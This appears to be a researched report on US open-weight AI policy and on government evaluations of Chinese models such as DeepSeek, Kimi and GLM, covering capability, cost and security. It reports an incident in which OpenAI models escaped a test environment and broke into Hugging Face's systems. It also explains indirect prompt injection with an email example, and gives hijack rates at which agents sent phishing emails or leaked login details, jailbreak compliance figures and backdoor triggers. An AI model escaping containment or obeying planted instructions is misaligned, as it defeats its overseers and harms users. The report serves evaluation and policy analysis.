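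The White House has not explained the exemption either. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that officials may have seen little use in reviewing safeguards that anyone can remove after downloading a model. That is a good reason not to rely on the safeguards, but the government could instead test what a model can do without them. Testing an open model can prevent harm only if it happens before release.

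According to Tech Brew, the more likely motive was to encourage American companies to compete with Chinese open models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source" and wanted the whole world to prefer it.

In practice the exemption may have changed little at first. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model for hacking was Chinese and well behind the best closed models, so an American open model would probably not have met the standard. Likewise, when the diffusion rule exempted open weights, BIS knew of no open model above the rule's threshold. The new exemption will matter if an American company publishes an open model as good at hacking as the best closed ones.

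Later in August, OSTP published a national security technology strategy that named 15 critical technology areas. Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that AI is one of them, with 12 subfields, but that the 24-page document never mentions open weights. This is weak evidence that the administration had lost interest, because OSTP described its lists as incomplete and publishing the weights is a way of releasing a model, not a separate technology. Stan also notes that OSTP still had to produce an AI plan, probably the research plan that the Action Plan had recommended a year earlier.

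### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports soon followed that the administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. The industry published its letter against restrictions four days after those reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Willison (2026) recorded in *Open letters about AI development* that the number of signatories had grown from 25 to 235 by 2 August.

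The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), acknowledges that open weights carry risks but argues against restrictions, because defenders need models as capable as attackers' models and outside researchers can find and fix flaws in an open model. It also warns that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. The signatories asked the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". The Action Plan had recommended expanding access to computing power a year earlier, so the signatories evidently thought the government still had work to do.

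Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later. He opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models, saying a ban would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States, whether or not it published them. He proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

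Both sides have commercial interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia gains from every model that needs its chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed models.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. An incident in July supports the letter. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused for security reasons, according to Axios, so the company used open models on its own machines. The models that broke in were also closed, which shows that keeping weights private does not prevent serious accidents. But developers of closed models could avoid such refusals by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, so this argument for open weights depends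 partly on whether they do.

Other evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage. Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix before users receive it in an update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In a study from October 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese open model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same model to identify urgent fixes, but they still have to update millions of computers, while an attacker needs only one that is out of date. The developer of a closed model could at least watch for such use and block it.

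Amodei expects the imbalance to be worse in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence would take years. He does not claim that current models can do this, and he says tests should settle whether the worry is justified. The letter does not address this risk.

If the proposed mandatory tests led the United States to block a dangerous American open model, people could still download an equally capable Chinese one. Amodei acknowledges that the tests would have to be global and would need China's agreement, but thinks agreement might be possible on biological weapons. Without it, blocking an American model could prevent a new danger only if that model was more capable than the best Chinese open model.

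In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the United States make safer open-weight models a national priority so that the rest of the world does not depend on Chinese ones. That would presumably require far more public money than the award to Ai2. Since users can remove safeguards, a safer model would have to lack dangerous abilities altogether. Amodei's reply mentions early research on training models in separate modules, which might let a developer leave a dangerous module out of the public version. Even if this works, attackers can choose a less safe model. The benefit would come from ordinary companies building their products on the safer one, which they would do only if it was also good and cheap.

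In September Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Mozilla had signed the letter, and it is unclear how much the letter influenced that outcome.

### American and Chinese open models in late 2026

At the beginning of December 2026, the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests, and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo led the American open models with 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. The three months are the difference between those two lags and do not predict how long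 Amazon will need to catch up.

Amazon's own comparison shows how much Ergo improved the American position. The table gives percentage scores on tests of software engineering (DeepSWE), automated work (AutomationBench-AA) and science (Terminal-Bench Science):

| Model | Developer | Software | Automation | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 77.9 | 73.3 | 35.7 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 74.2 | 70.0 | 21.3 |
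| GLM 5.3 | Zhipu (China) | 69.5 | 62.2 | 5.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | 67.3 | 45.6 | 2.9 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 56.6 | 49.7 | 1.0 |
| Beam | Reflection (US) | 42.0 | 48.5 | 1.0 |

Amazon ran most of the software and science tests itself, while the automation scores come from an independent leaderboard. Ergo is close to Kimi on software and automation but well behind on science. It beat Kimi on tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses, though Amazon designed that test. The leading Chinese models are ahead of every other American model in the table on software, science and automation.

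For setting global standards, use matters more than scores, and Chinese models also led in use before Ergo came out. In early October, Forlini checked the rankings on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers made the most-used open models, followed by Nvidia with its Nemotron model. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the next American open model, in 19th place. OpenRouter does not count use by companies that run a model on their own machines, so the rankings cover only part of the market. Lambert's Harvard lecture that month, *Open Language Models* (2026), included a timeline of key open-weight models. The last American entry was gpt-oss, from August 2025, and the four that followed in 2026 were all Chinese.

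## What did the government find when it tested DeepSeek's models?

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, concluded that DeepSeek's models were less capable than the best American ones, much easier to misuse, and more likely to repeat Chinese Communist Party claims. Its test results largely support those conclusions, but not everything the Commerce Secretary said about them. In 2026 CAISI found that newer Chinese models were still behind, but that DeepSeek's was cheaper than a comparable American model and another Chinese company's was much harder to hijack.

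### How CAISI ran the tests

Officials were testing Chinese models before the AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate them and publish the results. According to a former State Department official writing in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but indecisive Commerce Department leaders left the results unpublished for months. In early July 2025, two weeks before the plan came out, Pakistan Today reported in *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* that the State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models standard questions in Chinese and English to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions.

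CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September, and NIST summarized it in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested R1, the May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1, which DeepSeek released in August. It compared them with one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and three closed-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) included public ones and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

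CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them itself, as Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore describe the weights anyone can use, not DeepSeek's app or its handling of data. The researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

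### Capability

CAISI found that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI set out scores for eight of the benchmarks in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a later evaluation of a model from Moonshot. They are percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
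|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 | 83.2 |
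| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 | 84.3 |

V3.1 was about 30 points behind the best American model on both cyber tests and 12 points behind on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. It was 1 to 8 points behind on the knowledge and science tests. It beat Opus 4 on three of the eight tests.

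OpenAI released its three models in the same month as V3.1, so that comparison was fair in terms of age. It was less fair for R1, which was seven months older than GPT-5. R1's scores are most useful for measuring DeepSeek's progress, since V3.1 solved more than twice as many of the software tasks as R1.

The scores for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, help separate the effect of open weights from the effect of the developer. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight tests and lost only on the two cyber ones. Both models trailed GPT-5 on software, knowledge, science and mathematics, but gpt-oss trailed by more. A company that wanted to run a model on its own machines in the autumn of 2025 would therefore often have done better with V3.1 than with gpt-oss. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of openness, because gpt-oss has about 117 billion weights and V3.1 has 671 billion.

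Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That describes the cyber scores reasonably well, but not the other results. He also said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested no foreign models other than DeepSeek's, so it had no data on foreign AI in general.

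The harshest published criticism came from Eric Hartford, a developer who makes open models without refusals. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation a "political hit piece" and complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. CAISI did include gpt-oss, which is an open model, but it left out Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models. Hartford also objected that outsiders cannot reproduce the private benchmarks. This is a real drawback, but keeping the questions private prevents developers from training models on them, and private tests mattered a great deal when CAISI tested DeepSeek's next major model.

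### Cost

CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. CAISI compared the cost of reaching a similar result, which is a better measure than the price per token. Hartford mistakenly described the finding as one about the price per token.

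CAISI claimed in a heading that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but it had compared their cost with that of only one American model, which was too few to justify so broad a claim. The claim also went out of date almost at once. CryptoRank noted that the tests did not cover DeepSeek's newest versions. DeepSeek had released one of these, V3.2-Exp, the day before CAISI published, and had cut its API prices by more than half. If a job cost $1 on V3.1 and 65 cents on GPT-5 mini, it would have cost less than 50 cents on V3.2-Exp at the new prices, provided the new model used about as many tokens as V3.1.

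### Hijacking and jailbreaks

An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. In a hijacking attack, which NIST also calls indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's password.

CAISI ran such attacks in a simulated environment. Agents built on R1-0528, which it judged DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on login details. Agents built on V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest model, did worse, sending phishing emails 48% of the time, according to Daily Security Review. The multiple of 12 is hard to interpret without the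 American rate, because it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The 48% figure is more useful because it shows the attack often worked.

CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests, worded with a common jailbreaking technique to get around their refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%. The 8% combines open and closed models, so it does not show whether DeepSeek did worse than an American open model would have. Hartford says gpt-oss is also very easy to jailbreak, but offers no measurements. He attributes DeepSeek's result to less spending on safety training, which may be right but does not help a company choose a model.

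Both weaknesses are in the weights, but a company that uses the model can guard against them. It can make an agent ask a person before sending email, or deny it access to passwords. It can also run a second model that screens requests and answers, as Hartford recommends. Few large hosts appear to check the Chinese models they offer. A Just Security article found that Microsoft was the only major cloud provider to have said publicly that it tested one, and that Microsoft's documentation now leaves customers to evaluate such models themselves.

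Refusals wouldn't stop criminals, who can remove them from their own copies of both DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss. The 94% figure therefore matters most to a business that offers a chatbot to the public, and is weak evidence of how much DeepSeek adds to what a determined attacker can do.

### Party narratives and hidden flaws

CAISI asked the models 190 questions on politically sensitive subjects and counted how often they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party claims. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones, though their rates were still fairly low, at 5% and 12% according to Ticong. Hartford objected that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. Such a test would have been useful, but its absence does not undermine the result, because CAISI was counting false and misleading claims rather than opinions.

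Further training may not remove all of these claims. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the state's guidance. The problem may also affect answers unrelated to politics. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned a subject the Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet or Taiwan, according to Just Security.

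A Just Security article argues that CAISI has found Party alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Chinese. CAISI's November 2025 test of Kimi K2 Thinking is evidence against this. On an enlarged set of questions, the model agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528. It agreed with only 7% in English, the rate American users would mostly see, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic.

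CAISI did not report finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Hartford is right that the evaluation contains no evidence that the weights spy on anyone. But the evaluation does not prove that the weights are free of backdoors, because a tester who does not know the trigger will probably not activate the hidden behaviour.

NIST updated its summary of the evaluation on 20 November 2025 without explaining what it had changed. The figures for cost, hijacking and Party narratives match those Axios reported in early October, so the update did not change them.

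### Downloads and use

CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The starting point was low, because few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before R1. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, since one copy can serve a million customers and a single developer may download the same model many times for testing.

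The Kimi evaluation compared models' downloads from Hugging Face a month after release. Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many as R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss had at least twice as many as R1. DeepSeek's fame did not stop an American open model from finding users, although Chinese models later overtook gpt-oss on OpenRouter.

By mid-2026, the Chinese models in wide use came from several companies. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter that June, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). Just Security reports that Zhipu's models had also been built into the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf. Programmers who use these tools may not know that a Chinese model is processing their code, and a count of DeepSeek downloads would not include this use.

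### DeepSeek V4

CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. DeepSeek took the lead back in April 2026 with V4 Pro. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI put the model about eight months behind the best American ones, with these scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
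|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
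| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall capability score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall score comes from a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. CAISI gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

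p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each subject equal weight. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 led V4 by 460 points, so its odds were about 14 times as good. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. To express the lag in months, CAISI looked for the American model with a score similar to V4's, which was GPT-5, released eight months before V4.

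In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Much of the disagreement with CAISI comes from the choice of tests. V4 nearly matched the American models in mathematics, but was far behind on ARC-AGI-2 and on PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another language. DeepSeek could not have trained on PortBench's unpublished tasks. CAISI also committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 look bad, while DeepSeek was free to choose which tests to report after seeing its results.

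CAISI's conclusion on cost was the opposite of its 2025 conclusion. It compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, on tasks that both had solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new input, but less for output and only a fifth as much for input the model had already processed. That pricing suits agents, which reread the same files many times.

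### Zhipu and Moonshot

In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the June 2026 model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It matched GPT-5.2, then six months old, and on cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, then four months old.

CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model also resisted attacks that an automated system tailored to it for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as the closed American models. A Chinese open-weight model can therefore resist hijacking fairly well, which suggests that DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 came from how the company trained its models.

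GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when CAISI had it act as an agent and build working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. In these safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' external filters on and GLM-5.2 without any, because a company that downloads the weights gets no filters. This fairly compares what customers receive, but it does not separately measure how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

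CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July. They published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* a week after the model came out, before Moonshot was due to release the weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. When tested on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so on about 20. The simulated network had no defenders, so the one successful attack shows only that Kimi K3 could take over a small, poorly protected system.

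Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is still responsible for assessing foreign models and checking them for backdoors.

### How many months behind?

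Estimates of the lag range from three to eight months:

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 with American models, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| Epoch AI | Best open models with best closed ones, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, also at Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber only | 6–7 months |
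| UK AI Security Institute | Open models with closed ones, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, December 2026 | 3 months |

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones from any country. This explains little of the difference in their estimates, because the best open models of 2026 were mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American. The choice of tests matters more, and for V4 alone it accounts for most of the difference between DeepSeek's estimate of two months and CAISI's of eight. The British estimate and Barry's cover only cyber skills, and a model can be further behind in those than in mathematics.

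CAISI's results are sensitive to which tests it includes. GLM-5.2 and V4 had almost the same scores on the software, science and mathematics tests that both took, and GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only in cyber. Yet CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind and V4 eight. The GLM-5.2 assessment left out abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest subjects. The two-month difference is therefore weak evidence that China was catching up.

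Epoch AI's scores have wide margins too. It put Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 151.6, between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). That implies a lag of five to eight months. But the margin of error runs from 148, just below GPT-5, to 159, about level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of that error probably affects all the models alike, so the ranking is more reliable than the margin suggests.

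Some analysts measure the gap in test scores rather than months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. These percentages can't be converted into months, and they shrink when both countries' models approach full marks. V4 was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test and 39 points behind on the cyber test, so an average depends heavily on how many easy tests it includes.
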